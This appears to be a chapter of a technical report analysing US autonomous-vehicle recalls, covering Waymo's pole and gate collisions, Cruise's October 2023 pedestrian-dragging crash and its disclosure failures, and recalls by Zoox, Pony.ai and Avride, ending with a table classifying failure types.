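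A Waymo spokesperson described the fault to The Robot Report as "a mapping and software issue". The company began updating the map on the day of the crash and installed new software between 29 May and 3 June. All 672 affected cars were using the corrected map by 6 June. The Safety Board decided on the recall on 5 June, when the repair was almost complete.

The higher damage score can keep a car from hitting a pole that is missing from the map, such as a newly installed one. The hard edge keeps the car away from a pole even if the software misjudges it again, but only where Waymo has added the edge to the map.

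Waymo wrote that the map work would ensure the map met the company's specifications near poles, so the alley's map had probably fallen short of them. A test of the driving software on a correct map could have missed the fault, because the collision required both the low score and the missing edge. For the same reason, two cars with identical software but different maps could behave differently in the alley, so investigators need to know the map version as well as the software release.

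Waymo has not issued another recall over poles. This is only weak evidence that the repair worked, because the four conditions probably coincide rarely.

### Sixteen collisions with chains and gates

NHTSA was already investigating Waymo when the car hit the pole. It had opened the investigation, PE24016, on 13 May 2024 after 22 incidents, 17 of them collisions, according to its opening document. By 23 May the list had grown to 31 incidents, including the pole crash, which the agency identified from a YouTube video. Waymo counted seven collisions with chains or gates on that list, from 4 December 2022 to 25 April 2024.

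Waymo later told NHTSA about nine more collisions, dated from 28 February to 11 December 2024. At least one of these happened before the agency opened the investigation, so its original count was too low.

Many of the collisions happened in or near parking lots. Crash reports reproduced by Platform Aeronaut describe two of them. In March 2023, a car leaving a lot in San Francisco at 2 mph hit a chain strung between a road sign and a temporary pole, and the sign fell over. In April 2024, another car hit a hanging chain at 4 mph while turning into part of a lot in Santa Monica.

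In its recall filing, Waymo attributes the collisions to how the software detected the object or how it responded, but doesn't say how many fall into each group. In a detection failure, the software could miss a chain or misclassify it. In a response failure, it could detect a gate but underestimate the damage from hitting it, as with the pole, or predict that the gate would open in time.

A chain is hard to detect at a distance because it is thin and blocks little of the sensors' view. If a lidar's beams are 0.1 degrees apart, the gap between them is about 3.5 cm at 20 metres, so a chain 2 cm thick can fall between them. At 5 metres the gap is less than 1 cm, and about two beams should hit the chain at any point along its length. A car travelling at 5 mph can brake to a stop in less than a metre, so late detection alone is unlikely to explain the slowest collisions. The software may have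 filtered out the few signals it received as noise, or classified the object as harmless.

Chains and gates are also harder to map than poles. A property owner may put a chain across an entrance at night and remove it in the morning, so mapping it as a permanent hard edge would be wrong for half the day. NHTSA asked Waymo in *Information Request ID PE24016-2* (2024) how it chose private properties to map and how its cars dealt with traffic control devices that people had moved since the mapping.

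The agency counted gates and chains as traffic control devices when they control traffic on private property open to the cars. This sets a higher standard than avoiding a collision, because a car can squeeze through a gap beside a chain without hitting it and still enter an area the chain is meant to close to vehicles.

### From the November release to the recall

Waymo wrote that it had identified these collisions as an area for improvement and was already working on software updates before NHTSA opened its investigation. It continued to improve the software until the release of 7 November 2024, which reached the whole fleet by 26 December. Because the improvements came in several steps, comparing the November release with the one before it could understate their total effect.

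The last of the 16 collisions happened on 11 December, during the rollout. Waymo did not specify whether that car was running the old software or the new.

The November release came 23 months after the first known collision, while Waymo began installing the pole fix after eight days. Chains and gates vary more than poles, and Waymo could not rely on a map correction to keep its cars away from them. The company may also have given the problem lower priority because the collisions were slow and caused no injuries.

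Waymo's Safety Board did not decide on a recall until 1 May 2025. Before then, the company discussed with NHTSA how to evaluate the "comparative risk" of autonomous vehicles. Waymo may have argued that its cars were safe enough overall that these collisions did not require a recall, but neither side has published the discussions.

The recall covered 1,212 systems, although the fleet had more than 1,500 vehicles by then, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo Recalls 1,200 Self-Driving Vehicles After Minor Collisions* (2025). The remaining cars had probably joined the fleet with newer software.

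### Collisions after the update

Waymo had claimed only that the update made these collisions less likely, and some continued. Platform Aeronaut has copies of Waymo's reports on at least seven collisions after the whole fleet had the update:

| Date | Place | Object | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Tempe | Chain | 2 mph |
| April 2025 | Phoenix | Chain | 5 mph |
| May 2025 | Tempe | Chain | 4 mph |
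| July 2025 | Los Angeles | Barrier arm | 2 mph |
| September 2025 | Austin | Chain | 8 mph |
| November 2025 | Atlanta | Gate | 1 mph |
| June 2026 | Scottsdale | Barrier arms | 2 mph |

The fault therefore remained possible, but the number of collisions per mile had probably fallen.

Waymo's robotaxis had covered 100 million miles by July 2025, according to Asianet Newsable (2025). If they drove half of those miles before the end of 2024, the collision rate fell by roughly 75 per cent, from about one every 3 million miles for the 16 earlier collisions to about one every 12 million for the four from April to July 2025. Chance alone would rarely produce such a large difference.

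The actual improvement may be smaller, because the earlier total includes collisions that Waymo disclosed during the investigation, while the later one comes only from crash reports. Some light contacts may also go unreported. The report on Platform Aeronaut shows that Waymo did not learn of the damage to the Phoenix chain until 26 June 2025, about two months after the collision and six weeks after it filed the recall.

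In at least two of the later collisions, the car seems to have detected the obstacle but responded to it wrongly. Platform Aeronaut reports that a car in Los Angeles stopped for a closed barrier arm and then drove into it, and that a car in Atlanta stopped for a closed gate, then crept forward as the gate swung open towards it. Better detection of thin chains would not have been enough to prevent these collisions, because both cars had already stopped for the right object. The Atlanta car also needed to predict how much space the gate would take up as it opened.

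Hitting a gate is sometimes the best option. KPBS's *Push for local control of driverless vehicles continues* (2026) reported that a Waymo car in San Diego backed through a crossing gate at a trolley station on 16 November 2026. The car had stopped on the tracks as the gates came down, and its two passengers got out before it reversed, according to Mondo's *Robotaksi završio na šinama, pa ubacio u rikverc i probio rampu*. The car broke the gate and its own rear window, but a collision with a trolley would have been far worse. A rule that a car must never touch a gate could have kept it on the tracks. Stopping on the tracks was the more serious mistake, and the local transit agency is investigating why it happened.

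### Latent flaws or regressions

A latent flaw probably caused Waymo's collisions with chains and gates. Similar collisions occurred from December 2022 to December 2024, while Waymo issued many software releases, so a single bad update is unlikely to have caused them.

The fleet was growing quickly, so the larger number of collisions in 2024 does not show that the software got worse. NHTSA estimated that 444 vehicles had the system in May 2024, and the later recall covered 1,212. Individual releases could still have made the problem better or worse.

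There is less evidence about whether an update caused the pole crash. Waymo described one crash and did not blame a particular release. The missing map edge and the low score could have existed for years before a car pulled over beside a pole where they mattered. Alternatively, a retrained perception model could have lowered the score shortly before the crash, or a map update could have removed the edge. Waymo could check by replaying the crash with older releases and maps.

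### How NHTSA's investigation ended

NHTSA closed the investigation on 25 July 2025, after 14 months, and took no further action. It cited the two recalls and its analysis of the available data, as Shepardson (2025) reported in *US closes probe into Waymo self-driving collisions, unexpected behavior*. By then at least three cars with the updated software had hit chains.

NHTSA had found 367 reports, including 109 crashes and one injury, according to *Waymo Crash Report Investigation Closed by Safety Regulators*. This was almost 12 times the 31 incidents on its list in May 2024. Much of the increase probably came from Waymo's own records, because NHTSA had asked for every similar incident since July 2021, including contacts that could have caused damage but did not. The public reports that prompted the investigation were therefore very incomplete.

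The two recall filings describe 17 collisions, so they account for at most about one in six of the 109 crashes. The investigation also covered collisions with parked vehicles, which neither recall addressed. NHTSA may have judged the remaining crashes too minor or too varied to amount to a safety defect.

Neither recall addressed cars entering construction zones, which the investigation also covered. Less than nine months after NHTSA closed it, Waymo's cars began driving into closed freeway work zones.

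## Cruise's October 2023 crash and the pullover that followed

Unlike the recalls described so far, Recall 23E-086 concerns what a car did after a collision. On the night of 2 October 2023, a driverless Cruise car in San Francisco ran over a pedestrian whom another car had thrown into its path. It stopped, then drove on for about 20 feet (6 metres) with her underneath. According to Koopman's *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024), it came to rest with a rear wheel on her legs. She survived with severe injuries.

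Cruise hired Exponent, an engineering consultancy, to find the technical causes, and the law firm Quinn Emanuel to review what the company had told regulators. In January 2024, Cruise published both reports in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates paid robotaxi rides (Cruise, 2024).

Neither report is fully independent. Exponent relied on data from Cruise, and the public version of its report omits many technical details. Smith (2024) noted in a post for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society that Quinn Emanuel's clients included General Motors (GM), Cruise's majority owner. The firm's report does not cover GM's internal discussions. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, advises readers to assume that both reports present Cruise as favourably as possible. Findings against Cruise are therefore the easiest to trust.

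### The crash, second by second

The Cruise car and a human-driven Nissan waited side by side at a red light at Market Street, with the Cruise car in the right lane. When the light turned green, both drove towards a crosswalk on the far side of the intersection. Exponent timed each event from the moment the Cruise car hit the pedestrian. Koopman read the two earliest speeds from Exponent's graph.

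| Seconds from impact | What happened | Cruise car's speed |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | The pedestrian entered the crosswalk against a "Do Not Walk" signal. | 5.5 mph |
| −5.3 | She left the Cruise car's lane and entered the Nissan's. | 13.5 mph |
| −4.7 | She stopped in the Nissan's lane because oncoming traffic blocked her way. | 15.0 mph |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hit her at about 21.7 mph. | 17.6 mph |
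| −1.17 | She separated from the Nissan. | 17.9 mph |
| −0.78 | She landed in the Cruise car's lane, 21.5 feet ahead of it. | 18.4 mph |
| −0.25 | The Cruise car's software commanded it to brake and steer right. | 19.1 mph |
| 0 | The front bumper hit her. | 18.6 mph |
| 0.23 | The left front wheel ran over her. | – |
| 1.78 | The car stopped. | 0 mph |
| 1.83 | It began to pull over. | Up to 7.7 mph |
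| 5.8 | The software detected a problem with the wheels and began another stop. | – |
| 8.8 | The car stopped for good, about 20 feet further on. | 0 mph |

The Nissan's driver did not brake before hitting her, and later fled. Exponent's video analysis shows the Nissan's brake lights coming on 1.07 seconds before the Cruise car's impact, though its summary puts this about 1.7 seconds earlier. Either way, they came on before she landed in the Cruise car's lane.

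The Cruise car sped up the whole time the pedestrian was crossing in front of it, because its software correctly predicted that she would be out of its lane before it arrived. Koopman considers this inconsistent with California law, which requires a driver approaching a pedestrian in a crosswalk to slow down or take other action as needed to protect the person. Cruise could answer that she had cleared the lane in time, but the extra speed left the car closer to her when she landed in front of it a few seconds later. The car was 6.6 metres away at that point, and would have been about 20 metres away if it had held 10 mph after she left its lane.

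From 4.8 seconds before the impact, the paths the software predicted for the Nissan and the pedestrian were consistent with a collision between them. The software checked whether either might get in the Cruise car's way, but not whether they might hit each other.

Exponent calculated that the car could have avoided the pedestrian if the software had commanded it to brake when she landed, 0.78 seconds before impact. The command came about half a second later. Most people would have taken longer to react, but brakes take time to work, and the car had slowed by only 0.5 mph when it hit her. At a deceleration of 0.7 g, each additional tenth of a second of braking would have reduced the impact speed by about 1.5 mph.

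Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit the pedestrian too, since people typically need two to three seconds to react to an unexpected hazard at night. Exponent added in its summary that the collision may have been unavoidable even if the software had reacted to the Nissan's impact. This is hard to reconcile with Exponent's own calculation, because the Nissan hit her more than two seconds before the last moment when braking could have prevented the collision.

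Koopman objects that Exponent judges the car by inconsistent standards. Exponent in effect accepts the car's acceleration towards a pedestrian because a computer can predict her path precisely, then excuses the late braking because a human would have reacted more slowly. A driver who slowed down on seeing someone stranded in the next lane would not have needed quick reactions or precise predictions.

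Exponent was more critical of the pullover, writing that an alert human driver would have known that the car had hit something and would not have driven on without investigating.

### How the software chose to pull over

Cruise's software detected a collision when sensor readings passed a threshold. It then estimated the severity from factors including what the car had hit and whether the impact was at the front, rear or side. The severity determined how the car should stop. In this crash, a frontal impact should have led to an emergency stop, after which the car stays where it is. For a side impact, the software chose a less drastic "outermost lane stop", in which the car moves to the edge of the road.

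The software used the positions of the objects it had been tracking just before contact to work out where the impact was. By then it no longer had a reliable position for the pedestrian. It had tracked her for about 35 seconds before the Nissan hit her, but within a second of that impact it was recognising her only intermittently. It last classified her correctly 0.3 seconds before the Cruise car hit her.

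The public version of Exponent's report does not fully explain this lapse. A plausible reason is that a person tumbling over a car's bonnet and roof looks and moves very differently from someone walking across a road. The sensors may also have had trouble separating her from the Nissan. The Cruise car eventually braked because it detected "occupied space" in front of it, but it had not identified what was there.

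Just before contact, the car's body hid most of the pedestrian from its lidar, which could detect only her raised leg, bent out towards the next lane. The software therefore placed her beside the car and classified the collision as a side impact.

The car moved because the software had the wrong position for the pedestrian. Recognising her as a person would not have corrected this mistake. After a collision, the software treated everything except vehicles and other large objects as a vulnerable road user, so an unidentified object received the same response as a pedestrian.

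An error in the map also contributed. The car had already stopped in the outermost lane, where the maneuver should have ended, but the map mislabeled the edge of that lane, so the software determined that the car still had to move. With a correct map, the car would probably have stayed where it was, even though the software had assessed the collision incorrectly. Waymo's 2024 crash into a utility pole in Phoenix also involved both an incorrect assessment by the software and a faulty road edge in the map.

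The car set off again about a twentieth of a second after it stopped. Its software never determined that it was dragging the pedestrian, even though the left front wheel had triggered the anti-lock brakes as it ran over her and later spun because her body was holding the car back. Her feet and lower legs were visible to a side camera throughout. The software briefly detected her legs but did not identify or track them.

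The pullover ended because the left rear wheel's rotation no longer matched that of the other wheels. The software treated the mismatch as a malfunction and stopped the car. Stopping took three seconds, although firm braking can stop a car from 7.7 mph in less than one. Koopman points out that Exponent's "immediate stop" was gradual.

Cruise's cars could drive up to 100 feet, or a full block, looking for a place to pull over, so the wheel check may have kept the car from dragging the pedestrian much farther. But Cruise had designed this kind of check to catch faulty equipment, and if her body had interfered less with the wheels, the car might have kept going.

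### When a car should move after a collision

Moving out of traffic is sensible after many minor collisions. If another driver clips a robotaxi's mirror and the robotaxi stays in a busy lane, it may cause a second crash or block an ambulance, and its passengers may have to get out among moving cars. Cruise had a particular reason to clear the road quickly, because its stranded cars had blocked streets and interfered with emergency crews. Koopman suggests that criticism of these incidents may have influenced the design.

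The car was trying to reach what engineers call a minimal risk condition, which means only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash. The side of the road is usually a better place to stop than the middle if a car has a damaged mirror, but any movement can be disastrous if a person is underneath the car.

The car could have waited briefly instead of either moving at once or blocking the lane for an hour. Suppose that clearing the lane immediately, rather than a minute later, prevents 1 unit of harm on average, while driving with a person trapped underneath causes 10,000. Moving immediately is then worthwhile only if the chance that someone is underneath is below 1 in 10,000. The car had just hit an object that its software treated as a person, so there was no basis for treating the chance as that low.

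Cruise's remote assistance contractors in Arizona connected to the car within about five seconds, while it was still pulling over. According to a Cruise employee's notes, one operator had seen the pedestrian "flung onto hood of AV" and said you could "see and hear the bumps". Quinn Emanuel could not interview the operators to verify this. Koopman argues that the car should have waited for a remote assistant's confirmation before moving, or that Cruise should have kept a safety driver in the car.

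Waiting for a remote check would probably have prevented the dragging, but such checks are not completely reliable. The same remote team described the crash as a "minor collision", and a Waymo assistant wrongly cleared a car to pass a school bus in January 2026. A stricter rule would keep the car still until someone had confirmed that nobody was underneath. That might require a person at the scene, since a car's cameras cannot cover all the space below it. The rule would therefore sometimes leave a car blocking traffic after a harmless bump. Cruise could have made this less frequent by applying the rule only to collisions with something other than a vehicle.

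Notes from a Cruise meeting the next morning show that staff planned to tell NHTSA that the car pulled over because the remote team had labeled the crash a "minor collision." The label could not have caused the pullover, because the car began moving before a remote assistant could have assessed the crash. Cruise later confirmed to the California DMV that the car had started the pullover on its own.

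### The recall and its remedy

Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023) describes a defect in the collision detection software of 950 driverless systems. The defect could make a car pull over after a collision when it should stay still, which could happen after the car hit a pedestrian low on the ground in its path. Cruise updated the software and determined that the car in the 2 October crash would have stayed still with the update.

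Cruise did not explain how the new software determines when the car should stay still. It might estimate the point of impact more accurately, treat every collision with a person as severe, or keep the car stationary whenever the person's position is uncertain. The last approach would protect people in situations that engineers had not foreseen, whereas a more accurate estimate could still be wrong in another unusual crash.

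The October crash is an easy test for the new software because correcting the map label alone would probably have kept the car stopped that night. A harder test would keep the wrong label, remove the pedestrian from the tracking data and vary where she lay.

The remedy also seems to address only what the cars do after a collision. Cruise did not mention changing how its cars tracked a person hit by another vehicle, or how fast they drove near someone stranded in the next lane.

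On 3 October, the day after the crash, Cruise's engineering and safety staff asked whether to take the fleet off the road until they had a hotfix meant to help the cars detect pedestrians underneath them or beyond their immediate surroundings. Kyle Vogt, the chief executive, and Gil West, the chief operating officer, decided that the data did not justify a shutdown, given the cars' overall safety record. Vogt reportedly called the crash an "edge case". Driverless cars kept running in San Francisco for three more weeks.

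In the weeks after the crash, Cruise reviewed past driving and simulated similar crashes. On 26 October, it estimated that a similar collision, with a risk of serious injury, could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles, and it paused its driverless fleet in all cities. At that rate, if the fleet had driven a million miles since the crash, the chance of another such collision was about 1 to 10 per cent.

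Vogt was therefore right that the event was rare, but Cruise had an alternative to a full shutdown. It could probably have programmed its cars to stay where they stopped after any collision with a person or an unidentified object. That would not have required better detection, though it would occasionally have blocked a lane.

### A latent flaw

None of these sources attributes the pullover to a recent update. The recall covers software from 26 October 2021 to 26 October 2023, and Cruise did not name a release that introduced the problem. By contrast, its April 2023 recall over articulated buses listed exact software versions, according to NHTSA.

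Exponent looked for parts that had malfunctioned and found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the crash. The crash still led to a software recall. Koopman calls the problem a functional insufficiency, meaning the system ran as its designers intended but the design could not cope with the situation. The pullover is best treated as a latent design flaw.

An update could still have made the crash more likely. The public version of Exponent's report omits the car's software version, and Cruise has not published tests of older releases. Retraining could have made the software worse at tracking a tumbling person, or a map revision could have introduced the wrong lane label. But the basic weakness did not depend on either change, because a car could drive on after hitting someone without locating the person.

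### Why ordinary miles hardly test this behaviour

The flaw could stay hidden for so long because the software that responds to collisions does almost nothing on an ordinary trip. Cruise's cars had driven more than five million miles, and the company said this was the first pedestrian injury involving one of them. If Cruise's estimate of the risk was right, the chance of even one such collision in five million miles was only about 5 to 39 per cent. The absence of an earlier case was therefore weak evidence that the cars would respond safely.

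Most collisions would not have revealed the flaw either. When another driver rear-ends a robotaxi at a red light, pulling over may be the right response. The October crash involved a person on the ground in front of the car, a wrong estimate of her position and an error in the map. A company could record hundreds of minor collisions without encountering that combination.

In supervised test driving, the software rarely carries out its own decision after a serious impact, because a safety driver should take control at once. Engineers can check the logs to see what the car would have done, but only if a relevant collision occurs.

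Collision rates can also hide the problem, because a crash in which the car stops and stays still counts the same as one in which it stops and then drags the victim. A simulation that ends at the moment of contact would not show the difference either.

Engineers therefore have to create these situations. On a closed course, they can place a dummy in front of the car, beside it and partly underneath it, then check that the car stays still. In simulation, they can repeat each impact with missing tracking data, blocked sensors and incorrect maps.

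Cruise's review after the crash took about three weeks, so the company probably could have studied the problem earlier. Koopman reports that Cruise staff called the demand to track a pedestrian through such a crash "unrealistic" and an "insane hypothetical". But engineers needed only to consider that a person might end up under the car, which can happen with any vehicle, without imagining that a Nissan would throw a pedestrian into the next lane.

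### The incomplete account and Cruise's closure

More than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging before the company briefed regulators on 3 October. At the meetings with NHTSA and the DMV, staff tried to play a video of the whole event and waited for questions. Internet problems interrupted the video, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging. The company also left the dragging out of its first two written reports to NHTSA. Its press team kept telling reporters that the car had stopped immediately after the impact, even after senior members of the team knew otherwise.

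Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, mistakes in judgement and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators, but did not find that Cruise had set out to mislead them. Some evidence supports that conclusion. Cruise sent NHTSA the full video the same afternoon, and it discussed the dragging with San Francisco officials who had seen the video play without interruption. But notes from preparation for the NHTSA meeting show that a senior Cruise lawyer considered the car's second movement the "biggest issue", so Cruise's failure to raise it is hard to excuse.

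The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, saying that the cars might not respond safely to incidents involving pedestrians and that Cruise had failed to disclose the pullover. Koopman thinks the poor disclosure was arguably the main reason the company had to stop operating. It made the situation worse, but the DMV would have had good reason to restrict the cars even if Cruise had been completely open. On 26 October, Cruise's own analysis confirmed that a similar collision could happen again.

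Vogt resigned, Cruise dismissed nine executives, and in December it laid off 24 per cent of its employees, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). In January 2024 Cruise offered $75,000 to settle the CPUC's case over its incomplete disclosures and eventually paid $112,500. Later that year it agreed to pay a $1.5 million NHTSA penalty over its crash reports and a $500,000 criminal fine for submitting a false report.

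Cruise installed the pullover fix in its supervised test cars and promised to install it in the driverless fleet before restarting service. *Software may cause unexpected braking* (2024) describes a recall in August 2024, when Cruise was still updating a supervised test fleet. In December 2024 GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business, citing the time and money needed to expand it and growing competition. Cruise had not yet returned to driverless passenger service, so the corrected software never built up a record on public roads without a safety driver.

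## Failure types that recur across companies

Pony.ai, Cruise, Zoox and Avride issued eight more recalls. Several of these companies' mistakes resemble each other and Waymo's, although the companies wrote their software separately.

### Pony.ai's false alarm

In March 2022, Pony.ai, a robotaxi developer operating in China and California, issued the first recall of an automated driving system, according to Hope (2022) in *Pony.ai Recalls Three Vehicles With Autonomous Driving software*. The recall covered three test cars. On 28 October 2021, one of them was driving in Fremont, California, when a diagnostic check reported a mismatch in the car's location.

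Computers store many numbers with tiny rounding errors, so two calculations of the same position can differ by a meaningless amount. Pony.ai's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22E-016* (2022) explains that a check for mismatches wrongly treated such a difference as real and shut down the automated driving system (ADS) while the car was moving. Less than two and a half seconds later, the car hit a street sign on the median, but nobody was hurt.

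A rounding error caused a false alarm in a Pony.ai software check, but the car crashed because the software responded by shutting down instead of making a controlled stop. Pony.ai corrected the check that evening and updated the cars the next day. It did not mention changing what the car does when the check finds a real mismatch.

The affected versions start with a July 2021 release. Pony.ai determined this from its release records, which suggests that the faulty check was new in that release. If so, more than three months passed before the regression caused a crash. NHTSA asked for the recall in February 2022, almost four months after the repair.

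### Hard braking at Cruise and Zoox

NHTSA opened an investigation of Cruise in December 2022 after three rear-end collisions in which a Cruise car braked hard as another road user approached quickly from behind. According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-067* (2024), a car could brake unexpectedly because the software wrongly predicted the path of the vehicle or cyclist behind, the sensors became less precise at very close range, or the car reacted to a supposed danger ahead.

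Braking for a motorcycle behind the car makes sense if the software predicts that the motorcycle is about to cut in front. If the prediction is wrong, braking increases the danger. A motorcycle 10 metres behind a car and travelling 10 mph faster would reach it in about 2.2 seconds, or about 1.2 seconds if the car brakes at 6 metres per second squared.

NHTSA analysed 7,632 hard-braking events, which it selected by measures such as deceleration, regardless of whether the braking was appropriate. It concluded that Cruise cars had contributed to 10 crashes, four of which injured vulnerable road users, such as cyclists. Benzinga reported that Cruise counted eight collisions that might be related.

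Cruise told the agency that its cars braked unexpectedly much less often than human drivers and that updates had reduced the problem further. It disagreed that a recall was necessary but filed one in August 2024 to end the investigation, according to Claims Journal's *GM’s Cruise Recalls Nearly 1,200 Robotaxis to Close U.S. Probe* (2024). Cruise's *Recall Quarterly Report 24E-067* (2024) lists all 1,194 cars as remedied. That figure counts installations and does not measure whether the braking improved.

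Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, had two similar crashes within five days in April 2024, both in test cars with safety drivers. In Las Vegas, a car braked too hard for a cyclist beside it as a motorcyclist was accelerating to overtake, and the motorcycle hit the car from behind. In San Francisco, a motorcyclist riding between lanes approached quickly and crossed behind the car. The software wrongly predicted a collision and braked, which caused the motorcycle to hit the car.

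Zoox took interim measures the day after each crash. It updated its test cars in July and its driverless cars in November. Like Cruise, it argued that the braking was not a safety defect, but it agreed to file a recall in March 2025. NHTSA's *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2025) lists four collisions, two more than Zoox's chronology does. All four involved vulnerable road users, and three caused injuries.

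Zoox reported no further cases after 28 April 2024, and NHTSA accepted its data as evidence that the update had worked. This evidence is better than that for most recalls but still limited, because the fleet had only 258 vehicles and the interim measures, rather than the new software, protected them for the first three months.

### Zoox's other recalls

On 8 April 2025, an empty Zoox robotaxi in Las Vegas hit a car that had edged out of a driveway and then stopped. According to Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025), the software made an "inaccurately confident prediction" that the other car would continue into the robotaxi's lane. The software based its path on that prediction and could not correct the mistake in time. Carrier Management (2025) reported that the robotaxi braked hard, but too late to avoid the collision.

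Zoox found that the problem occurred only above 40 mph, where a car needs more room to stop. It first paused all its driverless cars, then allowed them back on slower roads while it tested the fix. It finished updating the vehicles nine days after the crash.

In May 2025, an e-scooter rider in San Francisco ran into a stopped Zoox robotaxi and fell beside it. The robotaxi began to move but did not touch the rider again. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025) explains that a stopped or very slow car could stop detecting a person lying next to it and drive on. Nineteen months earlier, a Cruise robotaxi had lost track of a pedestrian beside it and dragged her about 20 feet.

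Zoox wrote that its cars have a separate system that detects impacts and alerts remote staff. But the car moved just after the scooter rider hit it, so either the system missed the impact or an alert alone did not keep the car still. Zoox again paused its driverless service and installed a fix after 13 days.

Zoox issued its next recall because its cars sometimes crossed lane lines unnecessarily at or near intersections, in some cases stopping in front of oncoming traffic. The company found 62 instances between 26 August and 5 December 2025, none of which caused a collision. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E090* (2025) lists several causes, including wrongly labelled double-parked vehicles, unexpected route changes and clumsy attempts to avoid blocking cross traffic.

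The last of these resembles the conflict between rules behind Waymo's school bus recall. Zoox's update on 7 November dealt with only some of the causes, and the company installed another on 19 December. Zoox did not report how many of the 62 instances came after the November update, which would have helped show how well it worked.

On 20 June 2026, a Zoox robotaxi drove into a fire scene that was hidden by heavy smoke and not yet marked with cones. It braked hard, steered away and stopped, then reversed with remote guidance. Zoox recalled 105 robotaxis with software released since 23 April. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026) leaves the cause field blank, and the start date alone is not enough to tell whether that release made the cars worse in smoke. Zoox updated the software on 15 July.

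### Avride's lane changes

Avride tests its cars with an operator who can take over. NHTSA opened an investigation into Avride in May 2026, citing 21 incidents it had reported between December 2025 and April 2026. Avride then reviewed those incidents along with near misses and operator takeovers. It concluded that its cars could veer or merge towards a vehicle in the next lane with too little warning for the operator to prevent a collision.

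Avride had already released three updates between January and March 2026 that restricted these movements, and it finished installing them on 27 April. Avride's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059* (2026) states that these updates resolved the problem, but the recall covers all software before the 14 July release, which adds a collision warning for the operator. The warning is a sensible backup, but the recall's wider scope makes it less clear which version Avride considers safe.

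The stated cause, that the software could make inaccurate sideways movements "with high confidence", mostly restates the fault. The software might have missed the other vehicle, predicted its path wrongly or given too little weight to a collision.

### The recalls by type

The table covers US recalls, with Tesla's driver assistance recalls included for comparison. "Lost memory" means the software lost track of a person or instruction it could no longer detect. The table lists two types for a recall where the company's account supports both.

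| Recall | Date | Vehicles | Failure type | Link to a release or new domain | Evidence that the fix held |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla 21V-846, false braking | Oct 2021 | 11,728 | Wrong prediction | New release | Tesla could not reproduce the fault |
| Tesla 22V-037, rolling stop | Jan 2022 | 53,822 | None: intended behaviour | Release of October 2020 | Tesla planned to disable the function; poor stops remained in 2023 |
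| Pony.ai 22E-016, false alarm | Mar 2022 | 3 | Wrong response to a fault | Releases from July 2021 | None published |
| Cruise 22E-072, left turn | Aug 2022 | 80 | Wrong prediction | No release blamed | Cruise's check against the original crash |
| Tesla 23V-085, traffic violations | Feb 2023 | 362,758 | Unclear | No release blamed | Similar violations in a 2025 investigation |
| Cruise 23E-029, articulated bus | Apr 2023 | 300 | Wrong prediction | Release of January 2023 | Cruise's own check; service ended seven months later |
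| Cruise 23E-086, pullover | Nov 2023 | 950 | Wrong response to a crash; lost memory | No release blamed | No driverless service after the fix |
| Tesla 23V-838, driver attention | Dec 2023 | About 2 million | None: driver monitoring | No release blamed | Crashes continued; recall query |
| Waymo 24E-013, towed pickup | Feb 2024 | 444 | Wrong prediction | No release blamed | No later recall for this fault |
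| Waymo 24E-049, utility pole | Jun 2024 | 672 | Undervalued obstacle | No release blamed; map error | No later recall over poles |
| Cruise 24E-067, hard braking | Aug 2024 | 1,194 | Wrong prediction | No release blamed | Cruise's data showed a large reduction |
| Zoox 25E-019, hard braking | Mar 2025 | 258 | Wrong prediction | No release blamed | Zoox reported no recurrence; NHTSA accepted its data |
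| Zoox 25E-029, driveway | May 2025 | 270 | Wrong prediction | Releases from August 2024; roads above 40 mph | Tests before release only |
| Waymo 25E-034, gates and chains | May 2025 | 1,212 | Missed or undervalued obstacle | No release blamed | At least seven later collisions; rate probably lower |
| Zoox 25E-037, fallen rider | May 2025 | 270 | Lost memory; wrong response to a crash | Software from August 2024 | Tests before release only |
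| Waymo 25E-084, school buses | Dec 2025 | 3,067 | Conflict between rules; wrong prediction | Release of August 2025 | Violations continued; recall query |
| Zoox 25E-090, lane lines | Dec 2025 | 332 | Conflict between rules | Software from March 2025 | First update partial; none published for the second |
| Waymo 26E026, floods | May 2026 | 3,791 | Undervalued obstacle | No release blamed | Interim limits failed to keep cars out of floods |
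| Waymo 26E035, freeway work zones | Jun 2026 | 3,871 | Temporary road layout; conflict between rules | New freeway service | 11 more entries |
| Zoox 26E044, smoke | Jul 2026 | 105 | Missed obstacle | Software from April 2026 | None published |
| Avride 26E059, lane changes | Aug 2026 | 223 | Unclear | No release blamed | Avride's own review |
| Waymo 26E086, closed freeway lanes | Nov 2026 | 4,488 | Temporary road layout | Growing freeway service | No final remedy yet |
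| Waymo 26E087, police officer | Nov 2026 | 4,488 | Lost memory | No release blamed | Too early to judge |

Excluding Tesla, there are 19 recalls. Wrong prediction is the most common type, with seven recalls at three companies (Waymo, Cruise and Zoox). Missed or undervalued obstacles account for four recalls, conflicts between rules, lost memory and wrong responses to a crash or fault for three each, and temporary road layouts for two. These counts total 22 because four recalls have two types and Avride's has none.

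Some of these classifications are debatable. In Cruise's bus crash, the software still accounted for the hidden front section but estimated its speed incorrectly, so the case could belong with the other failures involving hidden objects. Zoox's lane-line recall also had causes that none of the six types covers well.

### Why the table cannot rank companies

Waymo has the most recalls, but ranking companies by recalls would be misleading, and dividing by fleet size doesn't fix the problem. Waymo's eight recalls come to about two per 1,000 vehicles in its latest fleet, compared with 15 per 1,000 for Zoox's five and 333 per 1,000 for Pony.ai's one. One software flaw normally leads to one recall whether the company has three cars or 4,000, so these rates mostly reflect fleet size.

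Larger fleets also reveal more flaws because they encounter more unusual situations, and their driving tests each repair more thoroughly. Most of the clear evidence that fixes fell short comes from Waymo, but Pony.ai's three test cars could have driven for years without encountering the same rare combination of conditions again.

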